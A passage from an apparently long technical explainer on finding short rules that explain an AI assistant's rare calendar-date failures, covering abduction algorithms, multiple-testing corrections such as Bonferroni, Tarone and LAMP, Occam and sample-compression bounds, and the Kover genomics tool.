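The engineer may be satisfied with a rule that explains some of the failures and is nearly always right when it fires. This is the aim of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation. Juba (2016), in *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples*, looks for a k-DNF rule h that explains an event c, such as "the assistant gets the day wrong". The rule has to meet two conditions:

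- Pr(h) ≥ μ, so the rule fires at least a set share of the time.
- Pr(c given h) ≥ 1 − ε, so the failure nearly always follows when the rule fires.

The minimum firing rate, μ, excludes rules that never fire, and the other condition requires rules to be precise. A precise rule can't fire much more often than the system fails, so μ can be at most about 0.3% in the calendar example.

The user also decides which features an explanation may mention. To explain why a car's key has been turned but its engine isn't running, Juba leaves out "engine running" because the explanation could otherwise just repeat the event. The calendar engineer should leave out "the user complained" for the same reason. Juba works with k-DNF because he found evidence that the task is intractable for single terms of unlimited length. The evidence is that a fast method for those terms would also solve the long-standing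 problem of PAC-learning arbitrary DNF formulas.

#### Elimination

If a perfect explanation exists, the learner can use the k-DNF procedure described earlier, which keeps every term that matches no passing case. Juba's proof requires (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (με) cases, where N is the number of possible terms and δ is the allowed chance that the learner fails. For 100 features and k = 2, N is 20,100. With μ = 0.3% and ε = δ = 10%, the bound is about 46 million emails, including about 139,000 failures.

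Tolerant elimination allows exceptions by deleting a term only if it fires on more than 8μεm passing cases, where m is the total number of cases. With 1,003 emails and the same μ and ε, the limit is 2.4, so a term with two false alarms survives. But the method keeps every surviving term, and their false alarms add up. If the best rule has an error rate of ε, Juba proves only that the learned rule's error is at most 64Nε, which here is 1.3 million times ε.

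The problem also arises outside the proof, for example when tags are rare. Suppose 100 tags each occur independently in 5% of emails. A pair then occurs in 2.5 of 1,000 passes on average, and slightly more than half of the 4,950 pairs have at most two false alarms. A rule joining these pairs with "or" would fire on roughly nine in ten new emails. The engineer can drop every pair that matches none of her three failures, but a few dozen would remain.

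#### Choosing a few good terms

Zhang, Mathew and Juba, in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning to Perform Exception-Tolerant Abduction*, reduced the error by selecting terms instead of keeping all of them. They adapted an algorithm for red-blue set cover, in which the aim is to cover blue items with sets that contain as few red items as possible. In the version closest to the engineer's problem, the blue items are failures, the red items are passes, and each set contains the emails that satisfy one term. The algorithm works as follows:

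1. Choose a limit X and discard every term with more than X false alarms.
2. Check that the remaining terms can still cover the required share of failures.
3. Temporarily ignore passes that match a large number of the remaining terms, since the final rule will probably fire on them anyway.
4. Repeatedly add the term with the fewest false alarms per newly covered failure, until the rule covers the required share.
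5. Restore the ignored passes and calculate the rule's error rate.
6. Repeat for every value of X and keep the rule with the lowest error rate.

For fixed k, this reduces the worst-case increase in error from a factor of about nᵏ to about √(nᵏ), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 features and k = 2, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

The guarantee still needs far too many cases for rare failures. Zhang and colleagues require at least

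[3(1 + γ) / (γ²(1 − γ)με)] × [C(2n, k) ln 2 + ln(4/δ)]

cases, where C(2n, k) counts the possible terms and γ, which is at most 1/3, is the share of the target coverage that the user is willing to lose. With the values used above and γ = 1/3, this comes to about 2.5 billion emails. The number is so large because the proof has to cover every possible k-DNF rule, including rules with thousands of terms.

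In *Learning Abduction under Partial Observability*, Juba, Li and Miller (2017) get a better result when a rule with only r terms is good enough. They delete terms with too many exceptions and then choose greedily among the rest. Their error grows roughly in proportion to r and only very slowly with the number of features. For two terms, their formula gives roughly 3 million emails, including about 9,000 failures. The formula omits a factor of 1/ε that the tail bound in their proof appears to require. At ε = 10%, including it would make these numbers ten times larger.

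There is a limit to how well a fast selection method can do in the worst case. *Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (2019) shows that choosing rules with the fewest false positives is as hard to approximate as red-blue set cover. *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2023) improved the best known approximation factor for that problem from about the square root of the number of sets to about the cube root. For 20,000 terms, the factor falls from 141 to 27, ignoring logarithms. Under an unproven conjecture, no fast method can do much better than the fourth root, about 12. With three failures, these limits matter little in practice, because the best selection never needs more than three terms.

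In experiments, simple greedy covering did almost as well as the new algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tested data with 100 features in which a random weighted vote decided each label, so no short DNF rule could be accurate everywhere. Tolerant elimination had an error rate of about 50%, no better than guessing. Greedy covering and the new algorithm did much better, with the new algorithm slightly but consistently ahead. On a simpler task, where a hidden DNF rule set the labels and 5% of them were wrong, tolerant elimination and the new algorithm both had error rates of about 6%. But that task had 50,000 training cases for each rule, including thousands of positives, so it doesn't show how well either method works with only three positives.

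Setting the target coverage too high can also force the algorithm to return an inaccurate rule. Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven events, in which a person's clothes are wet in three. They ask for an explanation that holds in at least six events, and the algorithm returns "raining OR not inside", which is wrong half the time. No rule that meets the target could do better, because any six of the events include at least three with dry clothes. Their alternative version avoids this problem by setting a target for recall, which counts only the failures that the rule covers.

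### With 3, 30 and 300 failures

The following comparison is an inference from the algorithms and from calculations with coin-flip features, not the result of a side-by-side test.

With 3 failures, exhaustive counting looks like the best option. It avoids the risk of choosing a bad first literal, and there are few enough short terms to check them all. If the engineer trusts her labels, she can list every short rule that fits, as VeSC-CoL does. If she doesn't, a frequency ranking will also include near misses, whose exceptions she can recheck. A large difference in frequency is weak evidence on its own, because about 300 of the 19,800 pairs will occur in all three failures by chance, each with a difference of about 75 points. A solver can also find a rule with a few exceptions, but she should have it return the next-best rules too, since several may score nearly the same. Three failures are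 too few for RIPPER to grow and prune terms reliably, and the guarantees for abduction don't apply.

With 30 failures, the largest difference for a pair of unrelated features is likely to be about 35 points, so real causes are easier to see. But there are now about 537 million ways to sort the failures into at most two groups, too many to try for most purposes. Integer programming and MaxSAT look most useful here, because they can choose several terms together and the problem is still small. Greedy covering is faster, but its choices depend on the scoring formula. Suppose "date" matches all 30 failures and 400 passes, while a rare irrelevant feature matches 2 failures and 10 passes. The rare feature catches more failures per false alarm, so a greedy learner that scores by this ratio would choose it. RIPPER would choose "date", with a gain of 38 compared with 5, because its formula multiplies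 by the number of failures covered.

With 300 failures, RIPPER has about 200 for growing its first term and 100 for pruning it, and an unrelated pair is unlikely to show a difference much above 10 points. RIPPER is then a sensible first choice because it is fast and handles several causes. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is worth trying if many of the failures have no short explanation, because the engineer can set it to cover only half of the failures. Its formal guarantee would still not apply, but she would now have enough failures to keep 100 out of the search and compare the methods on those.

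## Checking that a rule is not a coincidence

Suppose the engineer's search returns a three-literal rule that fires on all 3 failing emails and none of the 1,000 passing ones. She has no spare failures to test it on, but she can still check whether the fit could be luck. To do this, she asks how likely it is that some rule in her rule class would fit this well if the three failures had landed on emails at random.

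### Fisher's exact test

For a single rule chosen in advance, she can find the chance of a perfect fit by counting. She keeps the emails and their features fixed and imagines assigning three "fail" labels at random. There are 1003 × 1002 × 1001 / 6 = 167,668,501 equally likely ways to do this. If the rule fires on exactly three emails, only one of those ways puts all three labels on them, so the chance of a perfect fit is 1 in 167,668,501, or about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

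This is the simplest case of Fisher's exact test. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, give the general formula. With N cases, n failures and a rule that fires on x cases, the chance that exactly k of those x are failures is

C(n, k) × C(N − n, x − k) / C(N, x)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To get the p-value, the engineer adds up this chance for the k she observed and every larger k. The result is the probability of a fit at least this good if the rule has nothing to do with failure.

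Her earlier rule, which fired on 2 failing and 8 passing emails, has a p-value of 0.00027. Its precision of 20% is 67 times the base rate, a ratio called lift. Lift can be misleading when failures are rare. A rule that fires on only one email, a failing one, has a lift of 334, but its p-value is 0.003, which is weaker evidence than for the earlier rule.

High precision can also mislead when the outcome is common. In *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) describe a search of the benchmark dataset Covtype that ranked rules by frequency and precision. For each of the top 197,183,686 rules, the predicted outcome was less common among cases that matched the rule than in the dataset as a whole.

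### Correcting for the number of rules tried

The engineer found her rule by searching 1,293,600 three-literal terms, any of which might have fitted by luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of rules tried. The product is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them would do this well by luck, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Here it is 1,293,600 / 167,668,501, or about 0.008. Statisticians usually want the chance of making even one false discovery, called the family-wise error rate, to be at most 0.05, so her rule passes.

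The table gives the same product for other rule lengths and numbers of failures, always with 1,000 passes and a rule that fits perfectly:

| Literals in the term | 2 failures | 3 failures | 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 4,804 | 14 | 0.057 |

With three failures, a five-literal rule doesn't pass, because an upper limit of 14 on a probability rules nothing out. With two failures, even a three-literal rule doesn't pass. More passing emails also help. If a five-literal rule still fired on only the three failures among about 6,600 emails, its product would fall to 0.05.

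A three-literal rule that covers all three failures can still pass with one false alarm, because its p-value times the number of candidate rules is 0.03. With two false alarms the product is 0.08, and the rule doesn't pass. The rule with a p-value of 0.00027 doesn't pass even if the only candidates are the 19,800 two-literal terms, because its product is 5.3, though it may still be a lead worth an afternoon's investigation. For pairs of three-literal terms, the engineer would need six failures.

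The count has to include every rule she would have accepted, not just those she looked at before stopping. Suppose she tries one-literal rules first, then two-literal rules, and so on, and would have continued to five literals if nothing shorter had fitted. She can divide the 0.05 equally among the five lengths, giving each 0.01, and her three-literal rule still passes.

A result of 0.008 means that if the features had nothing to do with the failures, a search like this would return a perfect three-literal rule at most 0.8% of the time. This is not the chance that this particular rule is a coincidence, which also depends on how plausible the rule was to begin with.

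### Leaving out rules that could never pass

The Bonferroni correction is often far too strict because it counts rules that could never have passed. A rule that fires on only one email can't have a p-value below 3/1,003, or about 0.003, whichever emails fail. In 1990, Tarone proposed leaving such rules out of the count. This is legitimate because the engineer can identify these rules from the number of emails each one fires on, without looking at which emails failed. As *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* explains, a rule that can't become significant adds nothing to the family-wise error rate.

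The number of rules she has to count depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on the number of rules. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) defines Tarone's threshold as the largest σ for which

σ × κ(σ) ≤ α

where α is the allowed family-wise error rate and κ(σ) is the number of rules whose smallest possible p-value is at most σ.

Terada, Okada-Hatakeyama and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical significance of combinatorial regulations*, introduced a way to find this count for combinations of any length, the limitless arity multiple-testing procedure, or LAMP. Relator, Terada and Sese (2018), in *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis*, outline its steps, which for failure rules are:

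1. Set a cutoff λ equal to the number of failures, or to the largest number of cases any rule fires on if that is smaller.
2. Count the rules that fire on at least λ cases, and call this number k.
3. Calculate the smallest possible p-value for a rule that fires on λ − 1 cases. If it is at most 0.05/k, lower λ by one and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and accept every rule with a p-value of at most 0.05/k.

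Suppose 100 tags each occur independently in 5% of emails, and the engineer considers the 161,700 rules that require three tags. Most of these rules never fire, so LAMP stops after two rounds:

| Cutoff λ | Rules that fire on at least λ emails | 0.05/k | Smallest p-value at λ − 1 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 48 | 0.001 | 0.000006 | lower λ |
| 2 | about 1,170 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | stop |

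With LAMP, she now multiplies each p-value by 1,170 instead of 161,700. A rule that covers two of the three failures with no false alarms has a p-value of about 0.000006. The corrected value is 0.007 with LAMP and 0.97 with Bonferroni, so LAMP allows her to accept a rule that explains only some of the failures.

Terada and colleagues developed LAMP to study how combinations of proteins switch genes on. In human breast cancer data, they found significant combinations of up to eight binding motifs, the short DNA sequences to which such proteins attach. Relator and colleagues extended the method to patients' survival times and found combinations of up to 32 genes. They caution against first discarding genes that aren't significant on their own, because a combination can be significant even if some of its members aren't.

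LAMP leaves out rules that fire too rarely to be significant, but not those that fire too often. If the features are coin flips, a five-literal term fires on about 31 of the 1,003 emails. Even if such a term covered all three failures, its p-value would be about 0.00003, far too high after correction, yet LAMP would remove almost none of these terms. Llinares López and colleagues calculate the smallest possible p-value for these broad rules too, and leave out those that can't be significant.

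This changes the result for the five-literal rule that seemed to fail. Of the 2.4 billion five-literal terms, only about 17,000 would fire on ten or fewer emails, and the rest can't have a p-value below about 10⁻⁶. A threshold just under that value keeps the family-wise error rate below 0.02, and the perfect rule passes with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The earlier product of 14 therefore came from a crude correction rather than weak evidence. The 17,000 figure assumes that features behave like coin flips, which real features don't, so the engineer has to count how often her own rules fire.

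Under Tarone's method, raising the allowed error rate can cause a rule that passed at the lower rate to fail, because more rules then count toward the correction. *Improvements and Modifications of Tarone's Multiple Test Procedure for Discrete Data*, by Krummenauer and Hommel, sets out to fix this flaw. Zhu and Guo (2017) propose corrections that use each test's full range of possible p-values instead of only the smallest. They show that two of these corrections detect more than Tarone-type methods while still controlling the family-wise error rate, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

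### Shuffling the labels

Rules also overlap. "Date AND time zone" and "date AND time zone AND weekday" match many of the same emails, so when one fits the failures by chance, the other often does too. Adding up their probabilities of fitting by chance therefore counts many of the same coincidences twice.

The Westfall-Young method accounts for this overlap. It shuffles the pass and fail labels, searches all the rules again and records the smallest p-value. After thousands of shuffles, the engineer can see how often a rule would fit as well as hers by chance. According to Llinares López and colleagues, reliable results take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles, which is slow if each one requires a full search.

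Westfall-Young light searches only once. It prepares all the shuffled labels in advance and, for each rule, calculates the p-values for every shuffle together. When more than 5% of the shuffles have produced a p-value at or below the current threshold, it lowers the threshold and skips rules that can no longer reach it. With 10,000 shuffles, it was about a thousand times faster than an earlier program, FastWY, in 6 of 20 tests on item combinations. In another 6, FastWY ran out of memory. On a collection of enzyme structures, Westfall-Young light finished in 3.6 hours, while FastWY was still running after two weeks.

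For a perfect rule, the engineer can calculate the exact answer without shuffling. She counts the groups of three emails that some rule in her class picks out exactly, then divides by the 167,668,501 possible groups of three. The example with rare tags has about 47 such groups, so the chance of getting a perfect rule by luck is about 1 in 3.6 million.

### Duplicate failures

These calculations assume that any three emails could have failed, independently of one another. If the three failing emails came from one thread, they probably share most of their features, and a rule that matches one will often match all three. In that case, the engineer effectively has one failing thread among about 1,001 separate cases. Even if she tried only the 200 single literals, a rule that picks out that thread wouldn't be convincing, because multiplying its p-value of 0.001 by 200 gives 0.2. If two of the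 failures are near-copies and the third is separate, the two-failure column of the table roughly applies, and a three-literal rule doesn't pass there.

Duplicate passing emails also weaken the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 passing emails came from 250 threads of four near-identical messages each, and the three failures came from three other threads. She would then have 253 separate cases, and the product for a perfect three-literal rule would rise from 0.008 to about 0.49.

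Shuffling individual emails doesn't solve this, because it breaks up the threads. *Comparing functional annotation analyses with Catmap* reports a similar problem with groups of genes. When the analysis shuffled genes individually, several groups whose members are active together had small corrected p-values. Shuffling the labels of whole samples, which keeps those genes together, gave a different result, and the best group had a p-value of 0.02. The engineer should likewise treat each thread as one case, or shuffle labels between whole threads. She should do the same for failures from an automated search, which may be small variations on one input.

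### Features chosen after seeing the failures

Suppose the engineer finds a perfect two-literal rule that uses "mentions a Thursday", the feature she added after reading the failing emails. The product is about 0.0001 if she counts only the features on her list, but 0.053 if she counts the 8.8 million two-literal terms she effectively searched, so the rule doesn't pass.

If an analyst adds features to her table after reading the three failing emails, shuffling the labels of the finished table won't show whether her rule is a coincidence. Each shuffle marks three different emails as failures, and she would have had to read those and add whatever they had in common. The test is fair only if it repeats every step that depended on the labels. A computer can repeat the choice of a length cutoff or the removal of weak features, but it can't reproduce what she would have noticed in those other emails.

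### What a significant result leaves open

Fisher's test gives the same p-value to every rule that fires on all three failures and no passes, because it uses only the number of failing and passing emails each rule covers. In the earlier greedy-search example, "date AND time zone" and "attachment AND date AND time zone" both fit perfectly, although the second would miss most future failures. Even a very small p-value can't help the engineer choose between them, so she still needs to list the other rules that fit.

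A rule can also be statistically significant without describing the cause of the failures. If video-call links and time zones always occur together, a rule about the links passes as easily as one about time zones. A rule about "long thread" can pass just because of how she collected the emails.

She also can't infer from a significant result how often the assistant fails on emails that match the rule. The test rejects the hypothesis that failures are unrelated to the rule, but they would be related even if the assistant failed on only half of the matching emails. At that rate, it would have a one in eight chance of failing on all three of three matching emails.

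## Bounding a rule's errors without held-out cases

The engineer has no held-out cases for measuring how often her rule will be wrong on new emails, but she can calculate an upper limit on that error rate from the size of her rule class and the number of cases the rule fits. The limit is useful for false alarms, because she has 1,000 passing emails, but nearly worthless for misses, because she has only a few failing ones.

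### The Occam bound

Suppose a rule is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs. It gets a single random case right with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If the class contains H rules, the probability that at least one rule this bad fits all N cases is at most

H × e^(−εN)

by the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all N cases has an error rate of at most

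ln(H/δ) / N

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published this result in 1987 as *Occam's Razor*. It holds for every rule in the class at once, so it covers whichever one the engineer picks after seeing the data. The class doesn't have to contain the true rule, but she has to fix the class before seeing the data, and her cases have to be independent random draws from the inputs she will use the rule on.

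With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the bound for single terms over 100 features is:

| Literals in the term | ln(H/δ) | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 12.9 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 17.1 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 21.0 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 24.6 | 2.5% |

Short rules get a tighter bound because there are fewer of them, which leaves fewer chances for a bad one to fit by luck. The length itself doesn't matter. If the engineer wrote down one ten-literal rule before seeing any emails and it fitted all 1,000, H would be 1 and the bound would be 0.3%.

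The bound grows slowly with the size of the class. Going from 100 to 1,000 features multiplies the number of three-literal terms by about a thousand but raises the bound only from 1.7% to 2.4%. For conjunctions of any length built from 100 features, the bound is about 11%. For 2-DNF, which has at least 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ rules, the formula gives more than 300%, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

A similar bound covers rules that make a few mistakes. For a rule with one mistake in 1,000 cases, the calculation replaces (1 − ε)ᴺ with the probability of at most one mistake. This raises the limit for a three-literal term from 1.7% to about 2.0%.

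### Bounded fitting

The engineer usually doesn't know in advance how long her rule will be. A simple solution is to search from the smallest size upwards, as VeSC-CoL does, and return the first rule that fits all the cases, even if others of the same size also fit. This method is called bounded fitting. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer) applies it to description logics, a family of languages for describing objects by their properties and their links to other objects.

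To keep the guarantee, she splits δ among the lengths, as she did with the significance threshold. With δ = 0.01 for each of five lengths, the limit for a three-literal rule rises only from 1.7% to 1.9%. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) gives a general sample size for bounded fitting, which grows in proportion to the size of the true rule but only with the logarithm of the number of symbols available to describe it.

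Other sensible ways of choosing a rule don't have such a guarantee. Funk and colleagues show that for most of the description logics they studied, a learner that always returns the most specific fit, or always the most general one, may need more than a polynomial number of cases to generalize well. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (2026) extends the method to numerical features and proves that the guarantee still holds if each feature has a limited number of possible values, or if each object has a limited number of links. An engineer can limit the number of values by choosing her length cutoffs before seeing the data.

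Finding the smallest rule that fits the cases can take a long time. For nearly all of these description logics, Funk and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule of a given size fits is NP-complete, even with one positive and one negative example. Their program uses a SAT solver, and when no rule fits every case, it can look for one that fits as many as possible. Compared with three other tools, it had the highest or tied for highest accuracy on five of six benchmark datasets. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between test folds, but on a mammography dataset it reached 77%, while the next best tool reached 55%.

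### False alarms, precision and recall

The Occam bound, applied to all 1,003 emails, limits the overall error of a three-literal rule to 1.7%. This limit is of little use to the engineer, because a rule that never fires has a lower error. She learns more by applying the bound separately to the passes and the failures.

The 1,000 passing emails limit the false-alarm rate to 1.7%. If exactly 0.3% of emails fail, 100,000 new emails would include 300 failures, and the rule could raise about 1,700 false alarms. Even if it caught all 300 failures, the engineer could certify a precision of only about 15%, because about 1,700 of its 2,000 alarms could be false.

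For recall, she applies the bound to the three failures. Here ln(H/δ)/N is 5.7, or 570%, so she has to use (1 − ε)ᴺ directly, without the exponential approximation. The certified recall is

(δ/H)^(1/3) = 0.3%

The recall bound is weak mainly because the search covers a million rules. If a single rule fixed in advance catches all three failures, we can certify with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 37%, since a rule with 37% recall would catch all three with probability 0.37³, or 5%. With five failures, the bound would rise to 55%. If we don't assume complete recall, the certified precision of the three-literal rule falls from 15% to about 0.06%.

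These figures are upper bounds, not estimates of how the rule will perform. The Occam bound has to hold for every possible distribution of inputs, including ones designed to make a bad rule look good. In the coin-flip experiments with VeSC-CoL, almost no wrong five-literal terms remained after 1,000 passing cases, so a five-literal term that fitted was almost certainly correct. The Occam bound on its false-alarm rate would still be 2.5%.

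#### More passes don't raise certified precision

Suppose the engineer samples emails at random and gets m failures and n passes. The passes limit the false-alarm rate to ln(H/δ)/n. In a batch of m + n new emails, she would then expect about m failures and at most ln(H/δ) false alarms, whatever n is. If the rule catches every failure, its certified precision is

m / (m + ln(H/δ)) = 1 / (1 + ln(H/δ)/m)

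With 3 failures and 10,000 passes, the base rate and the limit on the false-alarm rate would both be ten times lower, so certified precision would still be 15%. Certifying 90% precision for a three-literal rule takes about 154 failures, regardless of the number of passes.

The table compares a three-literal rule found by searching with a single rule fixed in advance. The precision columns assume complete recall:

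| Failures | Precision, found by search | Recall, found by search | Precision, fixed in advance | Recall, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.3% | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 23% | 3% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 37% | 18% | 77% | 74% |
| 30 | 64% | 57% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 | 85% | 84% | 97% | 97% |
| 300 | 95% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

More passes do help if she has undersampled them. If she kept every failure but only 1,000 of 100,000 passes, the false-alarm limit is still 1.7%, but the base rate is 0.003%, so certified precision is about 0.2%. If she then checked the rule on the other 99,000 passes and it never fired, certified precision would return to 15%.

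The base rate is also uncertain. Three failures in 1,003 emails are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.08%, because at that rate three or more failures would appear 5% of the time. Using 0.08% instead of 0.3% lowers certified precision from 15% to about 5%. With 154 failures, the same adjustment lowers it only from 90% to about 89%.

### Why rare failures need large samples

Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, derive a similar result from overall error. Let μ be the base rate, and let s be the amount by which precision or recall falls short of 100%, whichever shortfall is larger. If precision is above 50%, they prove that

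μ × s ≤ overall error ≤ 3μ × s

For the calendar assistant, an overall error of 0.03% would therefore guarantee at least 90% precision and 90% recall. This guarantee requires precision above 50%, which always holds at that error rate, so the calculation doesn't need to assume complete recall. By the Occam bound, a three-literal rule needs to fit about 57,000 emails, including about 171 failures, to reach that error rate.

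The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, which Juba and Le show is unavoidable in the worst case. For some distributions, if there are substantially fewer cases, a rule in the class may well fit all the data and still have poor precision or recall. By the same argument, no method can reduce the number of cases Juba's k-DNF abduction needs by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the proof doesn't show that the shortest rule that fits will be bad, or that real emails resemble the worst case.

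Juba and Le compare their result with a rule of thumb that a training set should contain 100 positive cases. They consider that number reasonable for simple classifiers on data with 10 to 100 features, but stress that the learner also needs the negative cases to eliminate rules with too many false alarms.

People often try to correct an imbalance between passes and failures by discarding passes, duplicating failures or generating synthetic failures. Juba and Le tested eight such methods on four datasets. With three of the four types of classifier, the corrections improved both precision and recall in only 7 of 96 comparisons. The fourth type, random forests, benefited more often. On a drug-discovery dataset, a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on about 50,000 cases had 48% precision and 46% recall. Discarding negatives raised recall to 77% but cut precision to 0.2%. Training on about 950,000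 cases without correction gave 95% precision and 64% recall.

When more data aren't available, Juba and Le recommend using prior knowledge of the domain. For the calendar assistant, that could mean starting from what its developers already know about how it parses dates.

#### Low error and almost no recall

Diochnos and Trafalis, in *Learning Reliable Rules under Class Imbalance*, show how badly a rule can perform while satisfying an ordinary error guarantee. They used 100 coin-flip features and true rules that were conjunctions of 2 to 12 features, without negations. The learner returned the most specific conjunction that covered the positives. For an error of at most 5% with 90% confidence, the Occam bound asks for 1,433 cases. They ran 1,000 trials at each base rate:

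| Features in the true rule | Base rate | Median recall | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.563% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.781% | 100% | 89% |
| 8 | 0.391% | 25% | 39% |
| 9 | 0.195% | 0.003% | 8% |

With eight features in the true rule, a sample of 1,433 contains only five or six positives. About two of the 92 irrelevant features are true of all these positives by chance, and each halves recall, which explains the median recall of 25%. Precision was 100% throughout, as expected for the most specific conjunction.

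A different learner, limited to five features per rule, also lost precision. At a base rate of 0.391%, its median precision was 0.8% and its median recall was 6%, even though its error stayed below 5%.

Diochnos and Trafalis propose requiring a lower error rate. To guarantee a recall of at least 1 − γ, the learner must bring the overall error below γ times the base rate. With γ = 0.4, the sample must contain about 180 positives on average when the base rate is 12.5% or lower. The learner then found the exact rule in every trial, although only 60% recall was guaranteed. Coin-flip features are easy to eliminate, so about ten positives would normally have been enough.

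They also propose a method for finding a safe lower limit on an unknown base rate. The method starts with a guess of 1/8 and halves it until the data support the guess. At a true rate of 0.5%, this can need up to 36 million cases for 90% confidence, so the engineer is better off with an ordinary binomial calculation like the one that gave 0.08%.

### Sample compression

The Occam bound counts every rule the learner could have returned, which can be many more than necessary when there are millions of features. Sample compression instead counts the ways to reconstruct the learned rule from a few training cases, called the compression set. The remaining cases can serve as a test once the bound accounts for the number of compression sets the learner could have chosen.

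*Predictive computational phenotyping and biomarker discovery using reference-free genome comparisons* (Drouin, Giguère and colleagues, 2016) describes Kover, a program that uses this idea to predict antibiotic resistance from bacterial DNA. Each feature records whether a genome contains a particular sequence of 31 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are 4³¹ possible sequences, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Each of the 17 datasets had only 111 to 556 genomes, which together contained between 10 million and 123 million different sequences.

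Kover uses the set covering machine, an algorithm that Marchand and Shawe-Taylor published in 2002. It learns a single list of literals joined either by "and" or by "or". For an "and" rule, it works as follows:

1. Score each literal by how well it classifies the genomes that the rule hasn't yet rejected.
2. Add the literal with the best score. If several tie, choose the one that makes the fewest errors on all the training genomes, and break any remaining tie at random.
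3. Set aside the genomes that lack the new literal, since the rule now rejects them, and repeat up to a chosen number of literals.

This is a greedy method, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the learner that chose "attachment" first.

The compression set is a small group of training genomes, at most one per literal, that together contain every DNA sequence mentioned in the rule. One can then specify each literal by a position in one of these genomes, such as "the 31 letters starting at position 2,000,000 of the first genome", and by whether the sequence must be present or absent. The bound therefore depends on the number of positions in a few genomes instead of the number of possible sequences, 4³¹.

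#### The parts of the bound

Let N be the number of training genomes, z the number in the compression set, T the total number of nucleotides in those z genomes, and h the number of literals. Let r be the number of mistakes the rule makes on training genomes outside the compression set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most

1 − exp(−[ln C(N, z) + ln C(N − z, r) + h ln(2T) + Ω] / (N − z − r))

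Each part has a simple interpretation:

- C(N, z) is the number of ways to choose the compression set.
- C(N − z, r) is the number of ways to choose which of the other genomes the rule gets wrong.
- 2T is the number of choices for each literal: T positions, each with "present" or "absent".
- Ω = ln(π⁶(h + 1)²(r + 1)²(z + 1)² / (216δ)) divides δ among all possible values of h, r and z, so the learner can choose them after seeing the data.
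- N − z − r is the number of genomes outside the compression set that the rule gets right.

For example, suppose a one-literal rule fits all 500 training genomes, and its compression set is a single genome of 4 million nucleotides. With δ = 0.05, the compression bound on its error is 5.7%, while an Occam bound that counted all 4³¹ sequences would give 9.3%. If the rule got ten of the 500 genomes wrong, a training error of 2%, the compression bound would rise to about 15%.

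#### Choosing rules by their bound

Users usually choose the set covering machine's settings, such as the maximum number of literals, by cross-validation. Kover can instead train once with each setting and keep the rule with the lowest error bound, which leaves all the data for training.

In their 2016 experiments, Drouin and colleagues found that choosing by the bound took one sixth as many training runs as five-fold cross-validation. It also produced shorter rules, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

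Drouin, Letarte and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees*, made a larger comparison with ten-fold cross-validation, and also derived a similar bound for CART decision trees. Each setting needed one training run instead of ten. For the set covering machine, the results on four of the 12 benchmark datasets were:

| Species | Accuracy, by bound | Accuracy, by cross-validation | DNA sequences in rule, by bound | DNA sequences in rule, by cross-validation |
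|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. baumannii* | 84.9% | 85.7% | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| *E. coli* | 81.8% | 83.0% | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 95.0% | 95.3% | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| *S. enterica* | 91.3% | 90.7% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The largest of the 12 differences was 1.2 percentage points, for *E. coli*. These results probably don't carry over to rare failures, because every dataset in the 2019 study had at least 25 resistant and 25 susceptible genomes.

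With only three failures, choosing by this bound can select a useless rule. The calendar engineer has only 100 features, so she can name each literal directly instead of using a compression set. Each literal then has 200 possible values instead of 2T. A perfect three-literal rule gets a limit of 2.3%, slightly better than the 2.6% for a rule that never fires and misses all three failures. A perfect four-literal rule gets 2.8%, so the engineer would choose the rule that never fires instead.

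A rule can have a low error rate without identifying the cause. In the 2016 study, the rule for resistance to streptomycin in tuberculosis was wrong on 5% of test genomes, but it was identical to the rule for isoniazid, a drug that works differently. In the streptomycin dataset, 95.6% of the genomes had the same label in the isoniazid dataset, so a marker for one kind of resistance predicted the other. Drouin and colleagues needed six rounds of removing the misleading sequences and retraining to reach a gene known to cause streptomycin resistance.

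#### Compression for other learners

Pick-to-Learn (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) gives a compression bound for almost any learner. It starts with an initial model and an empty training set. It then repeatedly adds the case on which the model does worst and retrains, until the model handles all the remaining cases well enough. The final model depends only on the cases picked, which form the compression set.

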